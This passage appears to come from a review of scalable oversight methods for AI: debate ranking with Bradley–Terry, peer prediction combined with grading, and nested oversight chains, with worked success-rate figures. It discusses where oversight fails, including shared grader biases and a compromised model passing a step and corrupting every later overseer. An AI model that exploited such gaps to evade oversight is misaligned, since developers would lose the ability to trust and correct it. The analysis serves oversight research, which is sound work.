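*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses critiques to rank models rather than train them. It combines the outcomes of disputes using the Bradley–Terry formula, which also turns experts' choices into rewards. This lets a developer compare models on open-ended tasks without scoring every answer on an absolute scale. The paper describes formal verification as more powerful where it applies, but many tasks have no complete formal specification. The formula can't correct a mistake that recurs across disputes, just as it can't correct one that recurs across experts' choices.

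Peer prediction and grading might work well together, because peer prediction was the better guide to correctness with the smallest models and grading was better with the largest. A developer could score each answer both ways and send an expert the answers on which the scores disagree. This would save experts' time if the two methods tend to make different mistakes, but a wrong answer that both methods score highly would never reach the expert. Qiu and colleagues compared the methods but did not test them together.

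Some combinations of these methods mainly add assumptions. Training a reward model to imitate a debate judge makes large-scale training practical, but the developer must trust both the judge and the imitation. Using peer prediction to reward graders for predicting one another's marks could worsen a bias they share. If all the graders prefer long answers, length helps predict their marks, so a grader that ignored length could lose reward.

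Nested oversight adds an assumption at every step, because each model that passes becomes the next overseer. It can still help if the overseer has a large advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, but the two are evenly matched at the oversight game. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. By the formula of Engels and colleagues, overseeing the final model directly succeeds 50% of the time. With five steps of 160 points, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 88% of the time.

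If the game gives the overseer no advantage, the same chain lowers the success rate from about 1% with direct oversight to 0.2% with five steps. Both calculations assume that the steps fail independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors may instead build up from one step to the next. If one compromised model passes, every later step depends on an overseer that the developer was wrong to trust.
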